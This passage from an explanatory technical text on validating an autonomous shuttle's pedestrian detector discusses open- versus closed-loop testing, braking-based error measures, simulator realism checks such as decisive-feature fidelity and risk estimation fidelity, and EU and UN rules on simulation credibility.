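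Someone then has to look at the 16 misses. If 11 of them show a dark coat against a hedge, the team has found a fault to repair. If three show a poster that a labeller mistook for a person, the labels need correcting for both versions. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate part of this sorting. The method applies fixed rules to images in which every pixel is labelled, assigns potential detection errors to categories, and then calculates a filtered miss rate.

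### Measures tied to stopping

Based on the pass criterion set earlier, the team can record for each encounter whether the tracker was following the pedestrian by 12 m, the distance at which stable tracking began, and the length of the longest gap in tracking. For example, the detector may first find a pedestrian at 18 m, lose her at 16 m for 27 images, and then follow her from 11 m until the end. The gap lasts 0.9 s, during which the shuttle travels 5 m. The encounter is a miss despite the first detection at 18 m, because stable tracking begins only at 11 m.

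These figures depend on how fast the driver was going when the recording was made. If she slowed to 10 km/h on seeing the pedestrian, the detector had twice as many images per metre as it would have on a shuttle still travelling at 20 km/h. The team should therefore note the speed during the recording and give gaps in metres as well as images.

Kaul and colleagues turn a missed object into the braking it would demand. For a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's path, their equations reduce to

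required deceleration = v²/(2(R − v·t))

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the pedestrian and t the reaction time. Kaul and colleagues take the highest value reached while the object remains undetected. For the shuttle, with t = 1 s, the figure for a pedestrian detected at 10 m is 3.5 m/s², already more than the 3 m/s² assumed for its brakes, and at 8 m it is 6.3 m/s². Below about 7 m it passes 10 m/s², the cap that they use as the limit of emergency braking. Unlike a count of misses, the measure separates a detection that came slightly late from one that came far too late.

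The paper also has a matching measure for objects that aren't there, which multiplies the duration of a false detection by the average braking it would call for. In one recording, a phantom object stayed ahead of the shuttle for 19 seconds and would have called for a total of 7.2 m/s of unnecessary braking, more than the shuttle's speed. Across two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for criticality, so a team can review the remaining ones first. The paper recommends the measures for screening errors, not as a substitute for closed-loop safety tests.

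A wrong position can be as dangerous as a missed detection. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) lists overestimated distances among the errors that are typically critical for planning. If the shuttle places a pedestrian at 14 m when he is at 11 m, it will brake too late even though the detection is scored as correct. Testers can catch such errors by running the planner once with the detector's output and once with the labels, then comparing its commands. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) calls this planner-centric evaluation.

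Other researchers combine safety considerations into a single score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a street scene with nine labelled objects, of which the detector found five without any false detections. Precision was 100% and recall 55.6%, but the safety score was zero because one of the missed objects was a cyclist at risk of a collision. Such a score is useful for flagging dangerous failures, but the team needs the separate measures to fix them, because a score of zero doesn't show what the detector missed or at what distance.

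### Adding blur, fog, noise and obstructions

A team that lacks recordings of bad conditions can alter recordings made in good conditions by blurring the image, adding random noise or artificial fog, or pasting a cut-out van in front of a pedestrian's legs. The original labels remain valid, and the team can compare each altered image with its clean original. If the detector finds a person in the clean image but misses her in the foggy one, the added fog is the cause. Staff can increase the fog in steps to find the level at which the detector can't detect her consistently until she is closer than 12 m.

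These alterations imitate different problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensor hardware faults, which can cause noise and faulty pixels, from changes in weather or light. It puts unfamiliar objects in a separate category, such as people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images. Adding noise to summer recordings will not show whether the detector can recognize people in winter clothes.

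*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested how well artificial image corruption represents real bad conditions. The study ran models trained on clear street images on two kinds of test data: images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, at the middle of five strengths, and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models performed *semantic segmentation*, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person, so the results may differ for a pedestrian detector.

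Averaged over all 15 corruptions, artificial and real results had a correlation of 0.759 across models. For individual conditions the agreement varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' scores in artificial snow explain about 75% of the variation in their scores in real snow (a correlation of 0.867, squared), but their scores in artificial fog explain only 12% of the variation in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

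Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that developers don't need to photograph bad conditions, though they add that the corruptions are not equally reliable. The first conclusion goes too far for a safety assessment. A correlation shows whether the models that do better in artificial fog also do better in real fog, but every model might still lose 5 points in the artificial version and 30 in the real one. The evidence is also thinnest for dusk and light rain, which are both in the shuttle's ODD. Dusk is closest to the weakest pairing in the table, and light rain is not among the 15 corruptions.

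A failure in artificial fog is worth investigating because finding it takes almost no effort and staff can check it against real footage. A pass shows only that the detector tolerates that particular alteration, so the team still needs recordings made at dusk and in the rain.

### Steering networks that passed offline and failed in closed loop

All these tests are open-loop, and two studies by the same group measured how many failures such tests miss. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) examined two steering networks in 50 scenarios. The extended 2021 study added a third network and used 90 scenarios for the main comparison. The group calls open-loop tests on prepared images *offline* testing and closed-loop tests *online* testing.

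The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition run by the company Udacity. Each receives images from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. The competition data consisted of 33,808 training images from one video and 5,614 test images from another, each labelled with the human driver's steering angle. On the test video, which shows only sunny weather, the networks' average errors were between 0.9° and 1.4°.

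For the comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and buildings, and chose the 90 scenarios so that every pair of attribute values occurred at least once. Each network then took two tests per scenario:

- Offline, it predicted a steering angle for each image in a prepared sequence. It passed if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°.
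- Online, it steered the simulated car. It passed if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

The limits on heading error and sideways drift were matched by calculation. At 30 km/h, a car 2.5° off course drifts about 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds, a time taken from research on drivers' reactions.

| Study and network | Scenarios | Violations in closed loop | Of these, passed offline |
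|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 50 | 46 | 22 (48%) |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 50 | 41 | 17 (41%) |
| 2021, Autumn | 90 | 76 | 40 (53%) |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 90 | 72 | 57 (79%) |
| 2021, Komanda | 90 | 76 | 53 (70%) |

In the 2021 study, offline failures reliably predicted closed-loop violations. Of the 76 scenarios that failed offline, 74 also violated the limit in closed loop, and in the other two the road was too short for the car to drift that far. Passing offline was very weak evidence of safety, since 150 of the 194 scenarios that passed went on to violate the limit in closed loop. The car drove safely in 23% of the scenarios that passed offline, compared with 17% of all scenarios.

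These percentages are not a reliable guide to how a better system would do. The networks failed more than 80% of the closed-loop runs. Those scenarios included snow and fog, while the test video had shown only sunshine. If a system rarely failed, most offline passes would be followed by a safe drive, even if the offline test were just as poor at detecting the failures.

The build-up of small errors explains the missed violations. In one scenario the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet in closed loop the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. At the shuttle's 20 km/h, a vehicle that is 1° off course drifts sideways by about 10 cm a second, or 1 m in ten seconds. An offline test cannot show this drift, because every prepared image comes from a car that is still in the right place. In closed loop, the network has to detect and correct the deviation from a position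 that may be rare in its training video.

The offline measure also ignores the direction of an error. Suppose one network alternates between steering 1° too far left and 1° too far right, while another always steers 1° too far left. Both have a mean absolute error of 1°, but only the second drifts out of its lane.

It is uncertain how strongly this applies to the shuttle's pedestrian detector. If the shuttle fails to brake, the pedestrian comes closer and looks larger, which usually makes the next detection easier. But feedback could also do harm, for instance if the tracker loses the pedestrian as the shuttle slows and the planner releases the brakes. Although they tested only steering, Ul Haq and colleagues expect their findings to hold wherever a network's output affects its later input, and they consider offline tests sufficient for a system that only warns the driver.

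The study used simulated images for both its offline and online tests and did not drive a real car. This makes the comparison between open and closed loop fair, but it doesn't show how recordings compare with live driving. To check simulated images against real ones, the study matched 92 simulated sequences to parts of the test video with similar steering. The networks' average errors differed by 0.6° to 2.0° between the two. The study accepted differences of up to 2.5° as consistent, a generous limit for networks whose error on the real video was at most 1.4°.

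### Do better open-loop scores predict better driving?

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly compares whole driving models, which plan a path directly from sensor data. The traditional open-loop score for such a model is its *displacement error*, the distance between the path it plans and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* finds no significant relationship between this error and closed-loop driving scores for seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A perfect predictor would give −1, since a smaller error should mean better driving. In *DriveE2E*, the model with the largest displacement error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. Like those of Ul Haq and colleagues, these results suggest that a very poor open-loop score is a warning that a model may drive badly, but a good score is only weak evidence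 that it will drive well.

The 0.90 correlation reported earlier for eight models is based on a different kind of score, produced by NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives. NAVSIM follows the planned path for four seconds among the recorded traffic. The score penalizes collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress and comfort.

The closed-loop score in that comparison rewards completing the route and penalizes slow driving as well as measuring safety, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Ul Haq and colleagues. NAVSIM's progress component had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score. The collision component's correlation was only 0.45, which with eight models could easily be due to chance. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* attributes to penalties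 for slow driving. The 0.90 therefore gives an assessor little assurance about whether the shuttle will hit someone.

Disagreement can also have causes other than accumulating errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalize a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side from the human driver. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) identifies plans that score well but are hard for the vehicle's controller to follow. Smoothing the planned path without retraining was enough to win a closed-loop driving competition.

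Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one system. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as models of one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A shuttle team that retrains the same network on more images therefore has more reason to trust an improved score than a team that has replaced it, provided it also checks the results by condition.

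Some newer tests include images from slightly off the recorded path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores models in two stages of four seconds each and reports a strong correlation with closed-loop results from a simulator. The second version of NAVSIM also uses views rendered in advance near the human driver's path. These views can show whether a model recovers from a small deviation, but as *LaWanle* (2026) notes, the model never receives a view produced by its own plan.

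## Testing in a simulator and checking the simulator against real footage

Recorded video can't show what the shuttle's camera would capture if the shuttle braked late, but a closed-loop simulator can generate those images. The reliability of the test results then depends on how well the simulator imitates the campus, the camera and the brakes, so the team has to test the simulator as well as the shuttle.

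### How a closed-loop simulated test runs

The simulator stores the position and speed of the shuttle and of everyone around it, along with the light and the weather. It advances this record in small time steps. At 30 images a second a step lasts 33 ms, in which the shuttle covers 18.5 cm at 20 km/h. Each step follows the same sequence:

1. The simulator draws the scene from the camera's current position.
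2. A sensor model adds the camera's own effects, such as exposure, blur and noise.
3. The frozen detector and tracker process the image.
4. The planner chooses a speed, and the simulator holds the command back for as long as the real chain would take.
5. A vehicle model calculates the shuttle's new position and speed.
6. The other road users move, either along fixed paths or in response to the shuttle.
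7. A program records the new state and checks it against the pass criterion.

The next image starts from the new positions. The delay in step 4 is easy to leave out, but without it a slow detector looks as good as a fast one in the simulator, so the team should use the real shuttle's delay.

Simulators also differ in how finely they model traffic. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) describes four levels. *Macroscopic* models treat traffic as a fluid, and *mesoscopic* models treat it as particles without individual properties. *Microscopic* models give each road user its own speed and behaviour, and *nanoscopic* models also divide a vehicle into parts such as sensors and brakes. The shuttle's team needs the nanoscopic level for the shuttle and at least the microscopic level for pedestrians.

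Checking each part of the simulator separately isn't enough. An accurate brake model and an accurate camera model can still give a wrong result together if the simulator draws each image from the shuttle's position one simulation step earlier. Schütt and colleagues knew of no widely recognized way to validate simulation models together with the mechanisms that connect them.

### Three ways of producing the images

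In a hand-built 3D world, people model the shapes and surfaces of buildings, vehicles and pedestrians, and a renderer calculates how light falls on them. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on the Unreal game engine, works this way. Testers can put a pedestrian anywhere and know her exact position. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that errors can come from the modelled scene or from the sensor model. Both tend to make the images cleaner and more uniform than real ones.

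Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. Software adjusts a 3D model, which may be a neural network or a cloud of millions of small coloured blobs, until the model reproduces the recorded images. The software can then draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied. A reconstruction of the campus would include its real hedges and lamp posts without anyone modelling them by hand. But the software has to estimate surfaces the camera didn't record, such as the far side of a parked van, and the errors usually grow with distance from the recorded path. The shadows also stay where they were during the drive unless the software separates light from surface colour.

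A *generative world model* is a network that learns from driving video to predict the next images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. It can produce streets that nobody has modelled or filmed, but it may keep no explicit record of where objects are. If a pedestrian vanishes behind a van and never reappears, the team can't easily tell whether the detector missed her or the generator removed her. Some generators draw each image from a layout that marks which pixels are road, car or person. The layout can then serve as the labels, provided that the generator follows it.

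| | Hand-built 3D world | Reconstruction from a drive | Generative world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the images | Objects and lights that people have modelled | A 3D model fitted to recorded images | Patterns learned from driving video |
| New viewpoints | Anywhere in the modelled area | Best near the recorded path | Possible, but shapes may change |
| New situations | Any combination of modelled objects | Recorded objects, moved or removed | Wide variety, with less exact control |
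| Pedestrian's position | Exact | Estimated from the recording | Often unknown without a layout |
| Typical errors | Surfaces too clean and uniform | Smeared or missing surfaces | Objects that change or vanish |

Published results for the newer methods need careful reading. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports a strong correlation for its rendered views, but its developers measured this themselves, and they compared the views with another simulator rather than with driving on a road. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) report failures among ten generators that they trained themselves. These generators draw single images from layouts, so they are simpler than a world model. Three produced badly distorted scenes in all 36 images of one check. The other seven stayed close to their target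 images, so the failure came from how the group trained those three, not from image generation itself.

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. They also point out that an image remains synthetic even if a network learned its appearance from real footage. A test report should therefore not describe reconstructed or generated images as real video.

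A hand-built world suits tests of the shuttle's timing and stopping distance, which need exact positions. A reconstruction of the campus can show whether familiar backgrounds confuse the detector. Generated images may reveal unexpected faults, but someone has to look at each failure before the team acts on it.

### Searching for failures

The team starts with a sentence such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", which Schütt and colleagues call a *functional scenario*. Adding ranges for quantities such as distance and walking speed turns it into a *logical scenario*, and choosing one value from each range makes a *concrete scenario* that the simulator can run.

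Suppose the shuttle's logical scenario has five parameters: the distance at which the pedestrian appears, her walking speed, the brightness of her coat, the height of the sun and the amount of rain. Ten values for each give 100,000 concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds per run, one computer would take about 35 days to run them all. These figures, like the others for the shuttle, are illustrative.

The team also needs a safety property that a program can check, such as the gap to the pedestrian never falling below 1 m while the shuttle is moving. The program records the smallest gap in each run and subtracts 1 m, so a negative result is a violation. This number is more useful for a search than a pass or fail, because the search can next try conditions similar to those in a run that passed by only 5 cm.

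Common traffic measures don't suit every situation. One such measure, *post-encroachment time*, is the time between one road user leaving an area and another entering it. Schütt and colleagues mention a criterion that counts a scenario as non-critical if this time exceeds 1.5 seconds. A scenario in which a pedestrian leaves the shuttle's path three seconds before it arrives would count as non-critical, but the measure doesn't work for someone who stands still in the road.

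Before searching for perception faults, the team can give the planner the pedestrian's true position instead of the detector's output. If the shuttle still violates the property, for example because someone steps out well within its stopping distance, the detector is not the cause. The team would start the range for the search at 12 m.

The simplest search draws concrete scenarios at random. An optimizer instead runs a first batch, keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, changes them slightly and runs them again. If a dark coat and a low sun reduced the margin, it tries a darker coat and a lower sun. This usually finds violations sooner, but they may all have the same cause. The team should therefore group violations by cause and reserve some runs for other parts of the range. Neither method can vary anything the team left out of the scenario, such as the height of the van.

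Engineers then replay each kind of violation, check the images for rendering errors and, where they can, stage the situation on a closed road to rule out a false alarm.

### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

If 246 of 1,000 runs in a search violate the safety property, this doesn't mean that the shuttle would fail in a quarter of real encounters. As with the scenario types earlier, the team has to weight the results by the operational profile. *Importance sampling* does this for each run:

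estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is p/q, where p is the probability of that scenario in the operational profile and q is the probability that the search would choose it. The table shows an illustrative search that differs from real use only in how far away pedestrians appear.

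| Distance at which pedestrian appears | Share of real encounters | Share of the 1,000 runs | Weight per run | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 m | 2% | 80% | 0.025 | 240 |
| 14–20 m | 18% | 15% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 20–30 m | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is (240 × 0.025 + 6 × 1.2)/1,000, or 1.3%, while the unweighted share is almost 19 times as high. The search found faults efficiently, but the weighted estimate is very uncertain because only 50 runs covered the longest distances, where most real encounters occur. One violation there would add 1.6 percentage points. With no violations in those 50 runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at those distances is 5.8%, which could contribute up to 4.7 points to the total.

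The calculation also assumes that the search drew scenarios within each group in the same proportions as in real use. An optimizer doesn't do that, because it uses earlier results to choose each batch. The probability q may also be unknown. Zhao and colleagues note that in practice testers either know this distribution or approximate it. The team can avoid the problem by estimating the rate from a fresh sample, drawn from a distribution that it has written down, but this still gives only a failure rate in the simulator.

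### Repeating the same run

Two simulator runs with the same settings can end differently. Programs running in parallel may finish in a different order. If the simulator follows real time, a busy computer may give the detector fewer images. The TIGARS golf-cart simulator, for example, had variable timing. A graphics card may also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a closed loop, a tiny difference in one image can affect braking and therefore every later image.

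To check for this, the team can choose 20 concrete scenarios and run each ten times with the same *random seed*, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. A program then compares the logs step by step to find where the runs first diverge. Suppose that in one scenario the shuttle stops 1.1 m from the pedestrian in eight runs, which pass, and 0.9 m away in the other two, which fail. A single run has an 80% chance of passing. If that scenario fails once and the team retrains the detector, a pass on the next run is very weak evidence that the retraining fixed the problem.

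Once identical runs give identical results, the team varies the random seed and reports how far the results spread. EU rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to describe the variance of models with random elements and to make it possible to repeat a run exactly.

A simulator can be repeatable and still inaccurate, since a wrong brake model can give the same wrong stopping distance every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat random variation as something that complicates measuring the reality gap, not as part of the gap.

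### Comparing matched real and simulated scenes

Of the 235 studies on the reality gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues selected from 4,195 publications, 76% address ways to reduce it, such as making images more realistic or calibrating a vehicle model, and 94% report some procedure for validation or measurement. But only 61 studies, about a quarter, report metrics from more than one of four families: sensing and perception, behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

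The 94% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a study may show that its images have become more realistic without checking whether the vehicle brakes at the same moment, or may use another partly simulated test as its reference. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even several families of metrics do not establish that a particular discrepancy changed a test's verdict.

The shuttle's team can compare its simulator with reality at several levels by using the same scenes in both. It first selects, say, 200 recorded encounters that nobody used to build or tune the simulator, then rebuilds each one with the same camera position, lens, light and pedestrian path. Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates drives from the public road dataset KITTI, follows the original camera's path frame by frame. Alignment matters because a shift of a few pixels can be mistaken for a difference in how the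 detector works.

Next, the team runs the same frozen detector on the real and simulated images and compares four things.

| Level | Possible measures | Problem that a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Average pixel difference, structural similarity | A small difference in the few pixels that show the pedestrian |
| Outputs | Whether the detector found her in both, and at what distance | A correct detection that depends on a rendering error |
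| Evidence | Which parts of the image affect the output most | A failure rate that differs between simulator and road |
| Risk | Difference between the two estimated miss rates | Equal numbers of misses in different situations |

Results on these levels can conflict. In the benchmark by Safaei and colleagues, the generator with the largest average pixel error, 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1, was one of the three that produced distorted scenes. The generator with no special training objective had an error of 0.092. Yet when a network marked the drivable part of the road, its output on the distorted images overlapped more with its output on the real photographs (0.58) than its output on the ordinary generator's images did (0.38). Judging the generators by this overlap alone would have meant choosing one that produces badly distorted streets.

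The pixel error compares each generated image with its Virtual KITTI counterpart, while the overlap compares the network's output on that image with its output on the real KITTI photograph. The generators learned to imitate the look of Virtual KITTI, so a low pixel error doesn't show that an image looks real.

### Right output, wrong reason

*Decisive-Feature Fidelity* (DFF) compares the parts of a real and a simulated image that most affect a model's output. Safaei and colleagues find these parts by making small changes to an image. For a steering network, an optimizer looks for the smallest and smoothest change that moves the steering output by about 0.1. A *decisive map* shows the size of the change at each pixel, so if the optimizer mainly changed the lane markings, the map is bright there.

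The calculation averages each map over a grid of 16 × 16 cells and compares the two grids:

DFF = (1/N) · Σ (Mᵣ(p) − Mₛ(p))²

N is the number of cells, and Mᵣ(p) and Mₛ(p) are the values of the real and simulated maps in cell p. Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so lower values mean closer agreement. Its scale depends on the network and the optimizer's settings, so a team can't compare the DFF of a steering network with that of a pedestrian detector.

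In an illustrative case with four cells, the shuttle's detector gives a pedestrian the same confidence, 0.9, in a real image and in two simulated versions of it.

| Cell | Real image | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's body | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Her shadow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hedge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Empty road | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For simulator A, the DFF is (0.01² + 0.01²)/4 = 0.00005. For simulator B, it is (0.07² + 0.07²)/4 = 0.00245, or 49 times as much. Comparing outputs shows no difference between the simulators, but simulator B draws a sharp black shadow under every pedestrian, and the detector has responded to the shadow. A thousand successful crossings in simulator B would therefore be little evidence that the detector works on an overcast evening, when real pedestrians cast hardly any shadow.

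Safaei and colleagues ran a test of this kind to see whether DFF would detect a known wrong reason. They made two copies of a steering network and trained both on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. For the other, the patch carried no information, so the copy had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original network's steering output. Both copies then agreed equally well with the original, scoring 0.66.

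The decisive maps distinguished the two copies. In the copy that relied on the patch, the patch received 3.5 times the weight expected by chance for its area, compared with 0.7 times in the copy that used the road. DFF relative to the original network was 2.1 times as high for the copy that used the patch.

This supports the method for steering, but the patch was in a corner where there is little road to see, which made the test easier. The test also compared different networks on the same images, whereas a simulator check compares one network on different images. A preliminary attempt to plant a false cue in the synthetic images, using a simpler calculation in place of the usual one, produced no significant response. Similar altered copies also didn't work for the two networks that mark drivable road and lane lines.

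A high DFF doesn't show what changed, so *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to label the road, buildings, poles and other objects, then averages the decisive map over each type. Across 2,126 pairs of KITTI and Virtual KITTI images, buildings had less influence on both the drivable-road and lane-line networks in the synthetic versions, while walls had more. An engineer could use these averages to decide which surfaces in the simulator to inspect first, although the values for small objects are unreliable because those objects cover few grid cells.

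### The ten-generator benchmark

In their main benchmark, Safaei and colleagues tested whether similar outputs also indicate similar decisive maps. They used 96 image pairs from three scenes, ten generators and three frozen networks, for steering, drivable road and lane lines. If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with DFF.

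| Network | Correlation between output agreement and DFF | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

All three correlations are weak, and the one for steering has the opposite sign from what one would expect. On 60 pairs from two scenes that the generators had not trained on, the correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02. Measures of visual similarity also mostly predicted DFF poorly.

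The study also found that 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%) looked good on images and outputs but had a large difference in evidence. A team that checks only images and outputs would miss these cases, but they are not much more common than the 13.5% expected if the evidence scores were unrelated to the image and output scores.

The correlation may be weak partly because evidence is hard to measure. Safaei and colleagues repeated the calculation using another common method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The two methods ranked the differences similarly for drivable road, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlations for steering and lane lines were only 0.13 and 0.11. The measure depends too much on the method to be a precise score for either of those networks. The drivable-road result is easier to trust, and there, too, output agreement was only weakly related to the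 evidence.

Output agreement was also low to begin with, as the ordinary generator's average score for lane lines was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The benchmark therefore gives little information about a simulator whose outputs almost always match those on real images, the case that would matter most for the shuttle. It covers individual camera images from one family of datasets and doesn't test pedestrian detection, video or braking.

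The group also tried to use DFF to improve the generators by penalizing some of them during training when the decisive maps for real and synthetic images differed. None of the nine generators trained this way had a significantly lower DFF or object-level DFF than the ordinary one. An earlier study by the group had reported an improvement, but it adjusted only a few settings and used a different split of the data, so it is unclear why the results differ. With 96 pairs, the new experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

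For now, DFF is best suited to finding cases for people to inspect. Checking all the benchmark's images took about 50 minutes on one graphics card, so computation is not a serious obstacle. Safaei and colleagues recommend blocking or questioning simulated evidence when its DFF value is high, but they don't treat a low value as proof of safety. The shuttle's team could start with simulated crossings that the detector passed, sort them by DFF and examine those with the highest values for shadows, outlines or other features that real pedestrians lack.

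### Comparing the estimated risk

An assessor ultimately needs to know whether a simulator gives a similar failure rate to the road. Zhao and colleagues propose *Risk Estimation Fidelity* for this comparison. A simulator meets the criterion if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

where θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ are the failure rates estimated from simulated and real scenarios, ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The difference between the estimates has three sources: chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample, and the simulator's own bias. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

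In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The team accepts a difference of 2 percentage points and requires 95% confidence.

| Attempt | Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Simulated rate | Probability of a difference within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
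| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | Just over 95% |

The probability rose on the second attempt mostly because the new estimate happened to be closer to 3.4%. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%. In the first attempt, the 500 road scenarios account for 86% of the random variation, so more simulation can't reduce it much.

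After passing the test, the example team runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%. Correcting the simulated rate with paired real tests requires an additional statistical model.

The criterion works poorly for rare failures. If the shuttle misses nobody in either 600 real encounters or 2,000 simulated ones, both estimated miss rates are zero and the simulator seems perfect, although it may be unable to reproduce the situations in which the shuttle would fail. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also useless for the shuttle's target of 1 miss in 10,000, because it is 200 times the target. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample will usually contain no failures when the true rate is very low.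 They therefore treat a failed test as a useful warning, but they don't consider a pass sufficient without other evidence about the simulator's physical models and development.

Similar rates can also come from different failures. Suppose the detector misses ten pedestrians in the 200 real encounters and ten in the simulated copies, a rate of 5% in each, but only two pedestrians are missed in both. If the eight real misses that the simulator did not reproduce all happened at dusk, the team has found a specific weakness in the simulator that comparing rates would not reveal. The criterion also treats errors in both directions alike, and Zhao and colleagues suggest changing it to reflect the greater danger of false confidence.

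### What EU and UN rules require of a simulator

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that simulated evidence for a fully automated vehicle is credible. It covers five factors: management of the simulation models; the team's experience; description of the models and their limits; the origin of the data; and verification, validation and the study of uncertainty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed other parts of the rules but not the simulator requirements.

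The regulation separates *verification*, which checks whether the software correctly implements its models, from *validation*, which checks whether those models represent reality well enough for their purpose. For instance, a simulator that solves its braking equation perfectly but uses the wrong tyre friction passes verification and should fail validation. The table shows what the shuttle's team might supply under the main headings.

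| Subject in the EU text | Illustrative evidence for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Scope and limitations | The simulator covers roads, speeds and light in the ODD, but can't draw raindrops on the lens |
| Origin of data | Camera settings and position accuracy for the 200 matched encounters |
| Verification | Halving the time step changes the stopping distance by less than 1 cm |
| Sensitivity analysis | Exposure time affects detection distance more than any other camera setting |
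| Validation | Detection rate, position over time and start of braking all meet tolerances chosen beforehand |
| Uncertainty | The simulated stopping distance may be wrong by up to 0.8 m |
| Record keeping | Every result has a software version, settings and a random seed |

The team has to work out how the uncertainty affects the result and add a safety margin. If the simulated stopping distance may be wrong by 0.8 m, the shuttle should stop at least 1.8 m from the pedestrian in the simulator to support a claim that it would stop at least 1 m away in reality. The regulation also asks manufacturers to distinguish random variation, such as passing clouds, from lack of knowledge, such as how much light a dark coat reflects. Measuring the coat can reduce only the second kind.

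The EU text sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality. Manufacturers define the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test. This makes sense because a steering test and a glare test need different limits, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. The suggested validation measures include detection rates, vehicle positions and when braking begins, but not the evidence a network uses. Simulator B, with its black shadows, could therefore do well on these measures.

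Under the regulation, the validation scenarios should also be enough to show that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios, although no set of 200 encounters can prove this. The manufacturer must keep its evidence in an up-to-date *simulation handbook*, and the approval authority may audit the documents or carry out physical tests.

The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the new regulation, number 185, requires manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on a safety case, safety management and monitoring in service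 than on fixed tests with pass marks. A June 2026 proposal for a parallel global technical regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

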